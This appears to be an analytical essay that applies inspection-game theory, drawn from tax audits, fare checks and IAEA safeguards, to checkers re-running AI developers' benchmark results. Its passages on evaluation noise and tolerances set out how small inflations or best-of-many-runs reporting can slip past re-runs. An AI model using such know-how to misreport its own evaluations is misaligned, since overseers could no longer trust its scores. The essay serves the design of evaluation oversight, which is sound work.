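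If the checker sets its re-run budget once a year, a mid-year increase in the penalty deters misreporting until the next budget. Real checkers may take several years to learn that they are finding less misreporting, and may never cut re-runs as far as the theory predicts. A later section covers experiments that have tested whether people behave this way.

The most important objection concerns whether the checker gains from the penalty. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) applies Tsebelis's game to tax evasion and calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. It also doubts that mixed strategies settle how rational players would act. The first objection is clearly right when the checker keeps the penalty, because a larger *F* then also raises *B*. If the checker in the running example received the penalty on top of the 20 it already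 gains from exposure, *B* would be 60 and only 3.3% of reports would be false. With a penalty of 90, the share of false reports would drop to 1.8%.

### When the checker keeps the fine

In July 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus used the case in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) to work out how often a transport operator should check tickets.

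The passenger either pays the fare *f* or travels without a ticket and risks a fine *b*. Checking one passenger costs the operator *e*. A dodger's expected fine is *b* times the inspection rate, so the passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when that rate is *f*/*b*. This is the deterrence condition again, with perfect detection and a fine that replaces the fare. The operator is indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected fine from a check equals its cost, which happens when the share of dodgers is *e*/*b*. If the fare were €2, the fine €40 and the cost of a check €1, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers would have no ticket. Doubling the fine would halve both figures, and Tsebelis's result does not apply because the operator collects the fine.

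Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly matched the formula for the inspection rate. But the model also implies that fines should equal the cost of inspections, and in Munich they covered about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel.

A third explanation is that the operator cared about deterrence as well as fines. An operator that kept checking even when checks lost money would face fewer dodgers and collect less in fines, or nothing if it deterred everyone. A treasurer who judged inspectors by the fines they brought in would therefore think effective inspections were wasteful. We can't tell from the Munich case which explanation is right, because it is an approximate comparison for a single city.

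Graetz and colleagues built a similar model of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each taxpayer has either a high or a low income and reports one or the other. The IRS does not commit to an audit rate in advance. It decides how many of the low reports to audit after seeing them, and an audit always reveals the true income. The IRS tries to maximize its revenue, including fines, minus the cost of audits. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers" who report honestly whatever the chance of an audit, and the rest are strategic.

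Suppose the tax is 30 on a high income and 10 on a low one, the fine is 20, and an audit costs 4. Catching an evader brings in 40 from the unpaid tax and the fine, so audits pay for themselves only if at least one low report in ten is false. A risk-neutral evader saves 20 if not audited and loses an extra 20 if caught, so evasion stops paying once the IRS audits half of the low reports. In equilibrium, the IRS audits half of the low reports, and a tenth of all low reports are false. If the fine rises to 60, these fractions fall to a quarter and a twentieth. When Graetz and colleagues instead assume that the IRS values only the hidden income it finds, the fine no longer affects evasion, as in Tsebelis's result.

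As long as enough taxpayers are strategic rather than habitually compliant, increasing the number of strategic taxpayers changes neither total evasion nor revenue. Suppose half of taxpayers have high incomes. If half of all taxpayers are strategic, 22% of the strategic taxpayers with high incomes evade. If everyone is strategic, 11% of them do, so total evasion is the same. But if fewer than about 11% of taxpayers are strategic, audits never pay for themselves, so the IRS audits nobody and every strategic taxpayer with a high income evades.

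The same could happen with AI evaluations. If 95% of reports in the running example came from developers that would never lie, at most 5% of reports could be false. A re-run would then be worth at most 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 to the checker, half of what it costs. A checker that had not committed to a re-run rate would stop re-running, and the few dishonest developers could misreport every time. The honesty of most developers is therefore a poor reason to go without a fixed re-run rate.

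### Commitment as the remedy

The checker can avoid this problem by committing to a re-run rate before developers report. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed a game in which the inspector may announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other player has already promised to follow the rules, so it can't respond by openly threatening to break them. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*, meaning that the inspector moves first by committing to an announced strategy (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

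Commitment does not require more re-runs. In the running example, the checker commits to the same 40% rate, or very slightly more so that honesty is strictly better for the developer. All reports are then honest, and the checker loses an average of 0.4 per report to re-runs. Without commitment, it loses the same 0.4 to re-runs and another 1.6 to undetected false reports, for a total of 2 per report. The developer's average payoff is 0 in both cases, so only the checker gains from commitment.

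Von Stengel finds the same pattern when an inspector has to spread a few inspections over many periods. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but with commitment the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally, in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the game without commitment. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the principle to safeguards inspections whose procedures the inspector discloses beforehand. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies.

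Developers may resent a permanent re-run rate because it implies that they might lie. Arms-control officials have made a similar complaint about game theorists, who always assume that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what a state would gain by violating the treaty.

Leshem and Tabbach argue that commitment is not always best for the enforcer. In their model, the enforcer can repair some of the damage by catching the offender, and can see how serious the offence is before deciding how hard to investigate. An environmental agency, for example, can measure an oil spill before it looks for the ship. If the agency commits to the same effort for every spill, it puts too much effort into small ones. If it waits to see the size of the spill, polluters have a reason to keep spills small to avoid a serious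 investigation. Waiting is better when sanctions are low, because promising to investigate deters very little in that case. The argument applies poorly to evaluations, because a checker can't see how false a report is until it has re-run the test and so can only base its effort on suspicion.

### How institutions make a rate believable

A checker's promise to re-run evaluations at a given rate is credible only if breaking it is impossible or against the checker's interest. The simplest way to arrange this is to set aside money that can be spent only on re-runs, so that skipping one saves the checker nothing. In the model, this brings *c* close to zero, which lowers the share of false reports, *c*/(*dB*). Leshem and Tabbach mention another version, in which the enforcer signs employment contracts with its investigators in advance.

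A checker that budgets for the worst case may leave much of the money unused. Suppose it promises to re-run 40% of the results that raise a warning sign, and 1,000 results arrive. To be sure of keeping its promise, it needs money for 400 re-runs, in case every result raises a warning sign. If only about 100 do, it needs just 40 re-runs. Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, looks for the smallest budget that still supports the target rate. Yim's proposed rule, "bounded simple random sampling", needs no more money than two more obvious rules, and with enough inspectees it comes close to the lowest budget possible. A checker that pools results from many developers could therefore make a believable promise more cheaply than several checkers with one developer each.

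A public lottery lets outsiders check whether the checker has kept its promise to re-run reports at a given rate. The checker numbers the reports as they arrive, and a public random draw that it doesn't control then picks the ones to re-run. Anyone can see whether it has published a re-run for each report picked. This only helps if someone, such as a funder, a court or the press, would punish the checker for leaving one out. A checker that deals with the same developers every year also has its reputation to protect, since developers would stop believing the rate after the first year of missing re-runs.

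A legislature can go further and write a minimum rate into law, which takes the decision away from the checker. But re-runs are easier to count than to judge, so a checker short of money could meet a 40% quota with quick, superficial ones. If this cut *d* from 0.5 to 0.25, the rate required for deterrence would be 80%, and the checker would deter nobody despite obeying the law. A law that sets a minimum rate therefore needs to set a standard for the quality of re-runs too.

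### Paying the checker

Whoever funds the checker can also raise *B* by paying a bounty for each false report it exposes. This lowers the share of false reports but can never bring it to zero, because a checker that depends on bounties would have no reason to check if every report were true. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, even derives the result in the title from an inspection game.

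Bova and colleagues (2024) show in *Both eyes open* how bounties can fail in a market for AI audits. In their model, auditors first choose to be high-quality or low-quality. High quality costs an auditor 1 and gives it a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a low-quality auditor detects nothing. AI companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart and has 1.2 to spend on an incentive for each company audited.

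Under "Adversarial Incentives", the government pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. In the cases that matter most, companies behave safely if they face a high-quality auditor and unsafely otherwise. A high-quality auditor therefore catches nobody and ends up with a payoff of −1. A low-quality auditor also catches nobody, but it spends nothing and ends up with 0. Auditors therefore choose low quality, and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a high-quality auditor never collects it.

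Under the proposed alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The high-quality auditor now deters the company and keeps its payment, which leaves it with 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The low-quality auditor loses its payment and gets 0. Any payment above 1 is enough in this example. Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. Auditors didn't invest in quality under bounties, but many, though not all, did under vigilant payments, and unsafe behaviour became less common. Combining the two schemes worked less well than using vigilant payments alone.

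Bounties fail here because companies see the auditor's quality before they act. In the two-by-two game, developers don't know which results the checker will re-run, so a bounty encourages re-runs. A real checker would face both situations, because developers can't predict which results a lottery will select but can easily find out whether the checker has skilled staff, enough computing power and proper access to the model. Bounties might therefore pay for more re-runs while leaving *d* too low.

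Vigilant payments are difficult to implement because the government must discover what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues rely on government monitoring of AI incidents. This could work for unsafe systems that cause visible accidents, but a false benchmark score may never cause one. The funder could instead have a second team repeat some of the checker's re-runs, or plant reports it knows to be false. Planted reports would also reduce the commitment problem. If they made up a tenth of all reports and the checker earned 20 for each one it exposed, re-runs in the running example would be worth their cost even if every developer were honest. The checker must not be able to tell planted reports from real ones, which would probably require some developers to cooperate.

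## Re-runs that miss false reports or accuse honest developers

The calculations so far assumed a value for the detection power *d*, usually 0.5. In practice, the checker partly determines *d* by choosing how far a re-run's score can fall below the reported score before the report counts as false. A narrower tolerance catches more false reports but also flags more honest ones.

### Why honest re-runs give different scores

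In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and randomness setting ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

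Results still varied with the randomness setting ("temperature") at zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and passed.

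A checker often can't prevent scores from varying between runs, since commercial services seldom guarantee that fixing the random seed will reproduce an answer, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that scores also vary because of the outside services a model calls during a test and the design of the scoring. A checker with no tolerance for lower scores would therefore flag about half of the honest reports it re-ran, because a second run is as likely to score below the first as above it.

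### Detection power and the size of the lie

Take a benchmark of *n* pass/fail questions and a model whose true score is *p*. If each run is an independent sample, a single score has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 500 questions and a true score of 75%, that is 1.9 points. The gap between two runs varies more, by a factor of √2, so its standard deviation is 2.7 points. To flag only 5% of honest reports, the checker needs a tolerance of 1.645 × 2.74 = 4.5 points. (This is a one-sided test for inflation. For deflation, the checker would look for re-runs that score too high.)

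Now suppose the developer adds *s* points to the score it obtained. The average gap between report and re-run rises from 0 to *s*, and the detection power is the probability that the gap exceeds the tolerance *t*:

*d* = Φ((*s* − *t*) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 500 questions, a re-run has a 0.57 chance of exposing a score inflated by 5 points, but only a 0.18 chance if the score is inflated by 2 points. With 2,000 questions, the chance of exposing a 5-point inflation rises to 0.98.

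If the gain is the usual 10, the penalty is 40, and an exposed developer forfeits the whole gain, deterring the 5-point inflation requires a re-run rate of 0.35 with 500 questions and 0.20 with 2,000. If a 2-point inflation also gains the developer 10, perhaps because it lifts the model past a rival, the required rate with 500 questions is 1.11, so even re-running every evaluation would not deter it. If it gains the developer only 2, a rate of 0.26 is enough.

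A developer can use these odds to decide how much to inflate its score. The next table assumes that each point of inflation is worth 2 to the developer.

| Inflation | Gain | *d*, 500 questions | Required *q* | *d*, 2,000 questions | Required *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2 points | 4 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 5 points | 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
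| 8 points | 16 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 15 points | 30 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

A checker that planned for 5-point lies on the shorter benchmark would re-run 35% of results. Developers could then profit from smaller lies, the most profitable being about 2.5 points, with an expected value of 1.3. They could profit even more from a 15-point lie, because the gain keeps growing even after a re-run is nearly certain to detect the lie. If the penalty is four times the gain whenever that exceeds 40, re-running 20% of results deters the 15-point lie. Small lies are harder to deter, and deterring all of them on the shorter benchmark requires re-running about 51% of results.

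*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarises a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the inspectee picks the violation that is hardest to detect. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector looks for the test most likely to detect that violation, then decides which false-alarm rate to accept. A developer's problem is slightly different, because the lie that is hardest to detect may bring too little benefit to be worth telling.

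Longer benchmarks help less than the table suggests, because each re-run costs more. For the 5-point lie, moving from 500 to 2,000 questions cuts the re-run rate from 0.35 to 0.20, but each re-run costs about four times as much, so the average number of questions re-run per report rises from 175 to 409. On cost alone, the longer benchmark makes sense only where the shorter one can't deter the lie at any re-run rate.

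### Re-running the same questions

These figures are pessimistic for a checker that re-runs the same questions the developer used. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because another equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder. The independent-samples formula includes both, but data noise cancels out when both runs use the same questions.

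Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions, never solves 20%, and has an even chance on the remaining 10%. Its true score is 75%, but only the last group varies between runs, so the standard deviation with 500 questions is 0.7 points instead of 1.9. A tolerance of 1.6 points then keeps false alarms at 5%, and the re-run detects a 2-point inflation with probability 0.64.

Real models fall in between. One model in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 63.5%. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 points for that average, but the measured figure was 1.1. At that level of noise, *d* for a 5-point inflation is 0.94, and at the median noise level of 1.5 points it is 0.76. The checker therefore needs to measure the noise for each model and benchmark before setting a tolerance. Wang finds that question-by-question results give a much better estimate of the noise than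 the spread of a few total scores.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise further. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level and the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about 9 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two systems, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. In a re-run scheme, the developer and the checker would each have to do that many runs. If the developer reports a single run, the noise in that run stays in the comparison however often the checker repeats the test. Even unlimited re-runs by the checker would raise *d* for a 2-point inflation only from 0.24 to 0.38.

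Requiring developers to report averages would also close a loophole. A developer could run an evaluation ten times and report the best score as if it came from a single run. That score is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 2.3 points at the median noise level. The score would be real but the claim about the number of runs would be false, and a re-run would usually not expose this because its result would fall within the tolerance.

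Sometimes the checker will want new questions, for instance to find out whether the model has memorised the old ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, according to ExecutiveGov. A re-run on new questions measures the second kind and brings back the data noise, so the 4.5-point tolerance is the right one. A large gap between the reported and re-run scores is also weaker evidence of misreporting, because a developer whose model had memorised the benchmark may have reported its score truthfully.

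### False alarms in the deterrence condition

Suppose that the checker penalises every developer it flags. An honest developer then loses *F* with probability *qa*, so honesty is worth −*qaF* instead of 0. Misreporting is still worth *G* − *qd*(*G* + *F*) when exposure forfeits the whole gain. Honesty pays at least as well when

*q* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*) − *aF*)

For the 5-point inflation on 500 questions, with *a* = 0.05, this raises the required rate from 0.35 to 0.38. The effect is much larger for small lies. A 1-point inflation worth 2 now requires a rate of 0.90 instead of 0.47. No rate deters a half-point inflation worth 1, because a re-run flags an honest developer 5% of the time and one who adds half a point only about 7% of the time.

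The denominator equals *dG* + (*d* − *a*)*F*, so the penalty *F* deters misreporting only to the extent that a re-run flags false reports more often than honest ones. If *d* and *a* were equal, only the risk of forfeiting the gain *G* would deter misreporting.

The table below shows the trade-off for the 5-point inflation. Its last column assumes that the checker re-runs at exactly the required rate and that all 1,000 reports are honest.

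| Tolerance | False-alarm rate | Detection power | Required *q* | Honest developers penalised per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 20% | 0.84 | 0.30 | 59 |
| 3.5 points | 10% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 4.5 points | 5% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 19 |
| 6.4 points | 1% | 0.31 | 0.67 | 7 |
| 7.3 points | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 4 |

A checker that cared only about its own costs would choose a tolerance so narrow that it flagged a fifth of the honest reports it re-ran. If it spent more on re-runs, it could widen the tolerance and issue fewer wrongful penalties, even though it would check more honest reports.

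Larger penalties don't reduce honest developers' losses in the same way. Raising *F* from 40 to 490 cuts the required re-run rate at *a* = 0.05 from 0.38 to 0.04, so the checker penalises far fewer honest developers. But each penalised developer loses much more, and the expected loss per honest report rises from 0.75 to 0.94. Becker's case for rare checks and severe penalties therefore looks weaker when re-runs can be wrong.

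Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, compare how punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty affect deterrence in a model where offenders keep what they take. If people are risk-neutral, the two errors weaken deterrence equally, because the first makes honesty less attractive by as much as the second makes crime more attractive. If people are risk-averse, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more, because a fine hurts more when a person has less money, and the innocent have no stolen money to offset it.

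They tested this on 192 students, who could each take €10 from a stranger at the risk of a €10 fine. In the first study, 29% stole when the courts made no errors. The share rose to 81% when half the thieves escaped punishment, and to 87% when the courts fined all the thieves but also half the honest students. In the second study, in which each student decided only once, 75% stole when half the thieves escaped and 92% when half the honest students were fined. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted the students' starting money to equalise the expected utility of stealing. The students evidently disliked unjust punishment only for what it cost them. Error rates of one half are far above anything a sensible checker would accept, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

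### Announcing the false-alarm rate

A checker that cannot commit to re-running evaluations stops once every report is honest, because re-runs cost money. Avenhaus shows that false alarms cause the same problem even when inspections are free. In his model of treaty verification, a false alarm harms both the inspector and the inspected state. If the state obeys the treaty, every alarm is false, so the inspector can only lose by inspecting. The inspector therefore stops, and the state then does better by violating the treaty, so full compliance is not an equilibrium when the false-alarm rate is fixed.

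The equilibrium is mixed instead, provided that inspection is accurate enough to deter a violation at all. If a false alarm costs the checker *E*, and *B* is again the value of exposing a false report, the probability *m* that a report is false satisfies

1/*m* = 1 + *Bd* / (*Ea*)

With *B* = 20, *E* = 5, *d* = 0.57 and *a* = 0.05, about 2% of reports are false. If each re-run also costs 1, the share rises to 10.7%, compared with 8.7% from the cost of re-runs alone. False alarms therefore increase false reporting modestly in this example, and would increase it more if a wrongful accusation seriously damaged the checker's reputation.

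Avenhaus restores legal behaviour by changing the rules so that the inspector always inspects and credibly announces a false-alarm rate in advance. A higher rate means a narrower tolerance and a better chance of detection, so above some critical rate the state prefers to obey. False alarms hurt the inspector, so it has no reason to exceed the critical rate. In equilibrium, the inspector announces exactly that rate and the state obeys, even though the state would do equally well by violating.

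The last row of the table above is close to this solution. If the checker re-runs every report, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% is just enough to deter the 5-point inflation, although each re-run has only a 0.20 chance of exposing it. The checker would have to publish the tolerance and keep to it. If it quietly widened the tolerance to avoid embarrassing disputes, it would remove the deterrent while still appearing to re-run everything.

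Avenhaus and Okada extend the result to inspections in several stages, where the inspectee can split a violation of fixed total size across the stages. The critical rate applies to the chance of a false alarm over the whole series, and the inspector chooses the test that does best against the split hardest to detect. They suggest that the inspector can wait until the last stage, when it has more information, if nobody gains or loses from the timing of an alarm.

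Waiting to judge several results together would help a checker catch developers that spread small inflations over many results. Suppose a developer adds 1 point to each of six 500-question benchmarks, and the checker re-runs all six and keeps its overall false-alarm rate at 5%. It flags the developer with probability 0.12 if it judges each result separately and 0.23 if it judges the average gap across all six. The second probability is still low, but the improvement requires no extra re-runs.

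### When more checking does harm

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add false alarms to their model of applicants who may fake their qualifications. An audit that catches fakers more often also flags honest applicants more often, in a fixed proportion. If deterrence is worthwhile, the share of correct decisions is highest at the lowest audit intensity that deters faking.

For example, suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, being caught is worth −9, and faking costs 0.2. Half of the applicants are qualified, and an honest applicant is one-fifth as likely to be flagged as someone who fakes. Faking is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection reaches 0.08, where 99.2% of decisions are correct. More auditing deters no one else and only flags more honest applicants. At a detection probability of 0.50, accuracy is down to 95%. Above 0.50, honest applicants find it too risky to apply,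 and accuracy falls to 50%.

Developers could drop out in a similar way if reporting were voluntary. At a re-run rate of 0.38 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer loses 0.75 on average by reporting honestly. A developer that gained less than that from publishing a result would withhold it, and outsiders would lose accurate information. Mandatory reporting prevents this, but honest developers still bear the loss.

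In the earlier worked case, the best penalty for a planner who counts the harm of false accusations is lower when audits are cheaper or false alarms are more common. A checker that finds a cheaper way to re-run tests should therefore make penalties milder and use part of the saving for more re-runs.

### Rules that finite samples can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator can enforce when it sees only a sample of a model's behaviour. They want every non-compliant provider to choose to stay out of the market and every compliant one to enter. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in testing.

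They prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. A minimum average score satisfies both conditions, because mixing two models that fall short can't produce an average above the minimum.

A checklist of several minimum scores usually fails. Suppose the rule requires at least 70% on each of two tests. One model scores 90% and 60%, another scores 60% and 90%, and both are non-compliant. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 75% on both tests and passes. The regulator can't prevent this by making the licence less generous without also excluding a compliant provider. The expected value of a licence for the mixture is the average of its values for the two models, so if a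 provider can't recover the fee with either model, it can't with the mixture. But then a provider with a single model that honestly scores 75% on both tests can't recover the fee either.

The regulator can accept that loss or replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. An average makes enforcement easier, but it lets a strong result on one test offset a weak result on another, which would be a bad trade-off if one of the tests concerned biological weapons.

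Singh and colleagues' result concerns whether a model meets a standard, whereas a re-run checks whether a report is true, and the two put the burden of proof on different sides. Singh and colleagues treat the provider as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise. In the simplest version, they cap the chance that a non-compliant provider passes at the entry fee divided by the licence's maximum value. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the figures from one of their experiments, that cap would be 6%. A checker with a 5% false-alarm rate instead presumes that the developer is honest and accepts the resulting chance of missing a false report. Putting the burden on the provider seems the better choice for a safety threshold, where a wrong pass could do great harm, but would be hard to defend for an accusation of lying.

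### Second re-runs and appeals

The checker can protect honest developers by investigating a flag further before imposing a penalty. In another of Avenhaus's models, the inspector resolves every false alarm completely, with a limited loss to both sides, and inspections continue. If an honest developer lost 2 in clearing its name instead of the full penalty of 40, the required re-run rate in the running example would return to 0.35.

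A checker can resolve a flag by running the test again and penalising the developer only if the second re-run also falls outside the tolerance. In the 500-question example, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.2%, but it also cuts detection power for the 5-point inflation from 0.57 to 0.41. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) if the two comparisons were independent. They aren't, because both use the same original report, and an honest developer whose first run was lucky will probably score below that report both times.

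The second re-run is still better than widening the tolerance to 6.4 points. It requires a re-run rate of 0.50 and leads to about 6 wrongful penalties per 1,000 honest reports, while the wider tolerance would require a rate of 0.67 and lead to 7. Only flagged results need a second re-run, so honest developers add few extra re-runs.

If the checker penalised a developer whenever either of two re-runs fell outside the tolerance, the false-alarm rate would rise to 8.8%. Singh and colleagues use sequential tests that avoid this kind of error. In their version, a licence is initially worth the entry fee, and each new observation multiplies its value by a factor that depends on whether the model did well. On average, a non-compliant provider can't profit, however long testing continues.

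A checker could keep a score that starts at 1, rises when a re-run looks more like the result of a false report than of an honest one, and falls otherwise. The checker would accuse the developer only if the score reached 20. An honest developer would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being accused, however many re-runs the checker added, provided the score allowed for luck in the original report.

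An appeal can use evidence that a re-run doesn't provide. An honest developer that got a lucky score can show the logs of its original run, with every answer and its score, while a developer that invented its score has to forge them. Suppose that appeals clear 90% of the honest developers that a re-run flags and 10% of the dishonest ones. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.5% and detection power to 0.51. The required re-run rate is then 0.39, hardly more than before, and wrongful penalties fall from 19 to 2 per 1,000 honest reports. The 90% and 10% are made-up figures, and the actual rates would depend on how hard the logs are to forge. The checker could make forgery harder by requiring a hash of the logs with the original report. A dishonest developer would then have to prepare the forgery before it knew whether its report would be checked.

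Compensation is another possible remedy. Rizzolli and Stanca cite earlier work in which making the state liable for wrongful convictions partly offsets their effect on deterrence. If developers that won an appeal were repaid for all their losses, including lost business, false alarms would matter less to honest developers. But dishonest developers that won would collect the same payment, so generous compensation is safe only when appeals rarely clear a false report.

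## Arms-control models for spreading few re-runs over many results and over time

The calculations so far dealt with one report at a time. A developer may publish twenty results for a single model and release several models a year, while the checker can do only a few re-runs. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem since the 1960s, and much of inspection theory comes from trying to solve it.

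### The safeguards problem

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then sends inspectors to verify the declaration. Their main worry is *diversion*, in which a state secretly removes declared material to build a weapon. A store may hold hundreds of containers, and the inspectors can measure only some of them, and only on the days they visit.

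According to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious game-theoretic studies of inspections in the early 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Later work focused on accounting for nuclear material and introduced statistical decision theory. *Inspection games in arms control* dates a further phase from 1985, with harder problems posed by new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea.

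The IAEA expects its inspections to deter diversion through "the risk of early detection", but it thinks this deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. Most inspections reassure other states that a state is honest. Re-runs could give similar reassurance about honest developers.

### Finding one false result among many

Suppose that a developer reports *N* results, of which *L* are false, and that the checker re-runs *R* of them, chosen at random. If re-runs are perfect, the checker misses every false result only when all *R* come from the *N* − *L* true ones. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

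1 − C(*N* − *L*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

where C(*N*, *R*) is the number of ways to choose *R* items from *N*. With 20 results and 4 re-runs, the probability is 0.20 if one result is false and 0.72 if five are. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) finds the same pattern on a larger scale. An audit of 10% of items selects at least one of fifty bad items with a probability above 0.99, but a single bad item with a probability of only 0.10.

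The IAEA works backwards from the detection probability it wants. If β is the acceptable chance of missing everything, its basic formula for the sample size is

*R* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*L*)), rounded up.

Its common targets are detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. For 20 results, the formula gives these numbers of re-runs:

| Target | One false result | Five false results |
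|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 |

The formula is an approximation, which Krieger and Burr test against an exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The error is small here. In the bottom right cell, 7 re-runs would be enough.

The IAEA can derive *L* from a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a store holds 100 containers of 2 kg each, a state has to empty at least four to get that much, and inspectors need to check 44 containers to have a 90% chance of finding one of them. If the state instead took half the contents of eight containers, 26 checks would be enough. If it took 5% from each of 80 containers, three checks would be enough, but only with instruments precise enough to detect a 5% shortfall. *Multi-stratum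 Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency calculates detection probabilities across this range, from a few large defects to many small ones.

Inspectors therefore combine methods, and under one common plan they take as few of the most precise measurements as possible. A checker could similarly re-score the developer's logged answers for many results and save repeated full re-runs for a few. Re-scoring takes little compute and would expose a reported total that doesn't match the developer's own logs.

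### Why a single lie is the hardest to deter

A developer may need only one false result, such as a bioweapons score just below the threshold that would delay a launch, rather than a significant quantity of them. The probability of exposing that one result is only *dR*/*N*. In the running example (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, and exposure forfeits the whole gain), this probability must be at least 0.20 to deter misreporting, so the checker must re-run 8 of the 20 results.

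Suppose the developer earns the same 10 from five false results worth 2 each. If a re-run exposes any of them, the developer is penalized and loses all five gains, because customers stop believing the rest of the report. Two re-runs are then enough to deter the developer, since they have a 0.24 chance of exposing at least one false result. Even if each false result were worth 10, for a total of 50, six re-runs would be enough.

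The checker can save re-runs by varying the re-run rate across results. Avenhaus notes that when inspectors divide their work into categories, they have to put more effort into those where violations are more profitable. Suppose a false report is worth 10 for two of the twenty results and 1 for each of the other eighteen. Deterrence then requires a re-run rate of 0.40 for the two valuable results and about 0.05 for the rest. That averages 1.7 re-runs in total, compared with 8 if every result were re-run at the higher rate. The checker still picks results at random, so the developer can't tell which ones are safe to falsify. But the checker has to know which results are valuable. If it mistakes a valuable result for an ordinary one, it will re-run that result too rarely to deter a false report.

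*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also recommends mixing random audits with ones chosen by importance or warning signs. When a quarter of the work is bad, 17 audits are almost certain to find a failure, but the same calculation requires 459 if only 1% is bad.

### Repeating the lottery

A checker that misses a false result in one audit may find it in the next. If it draws a new random sample each time, the probability of exposing a given false result within *c* audits is

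1 − (1 − *dR*/*N*)^*c*

This is how the 0.32 chance of detection in the example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (8 of 20 controls, *d* = 0.8) grows to 0.69 over three audits. Reaching 0.95 takes eight audits. The book argues that the number of audits matters less than the detection rate within each, but its example doesn't clearly support this. Raising *d* from 0.8 to 1 would increase the three-audit figure to 0.78, about the same as adding a fourth audit.

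The formula assumes that audits succeed or fail independently. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) makes the same assumption about inspections for hidden AI hardware, so two visits to the right site both fail with probability (1 − *d*)². But one reason it gives for a failed visit is that the owner has disguised the racks as ordinary servers, and a disguise that fools one inspector will probably fool the next.

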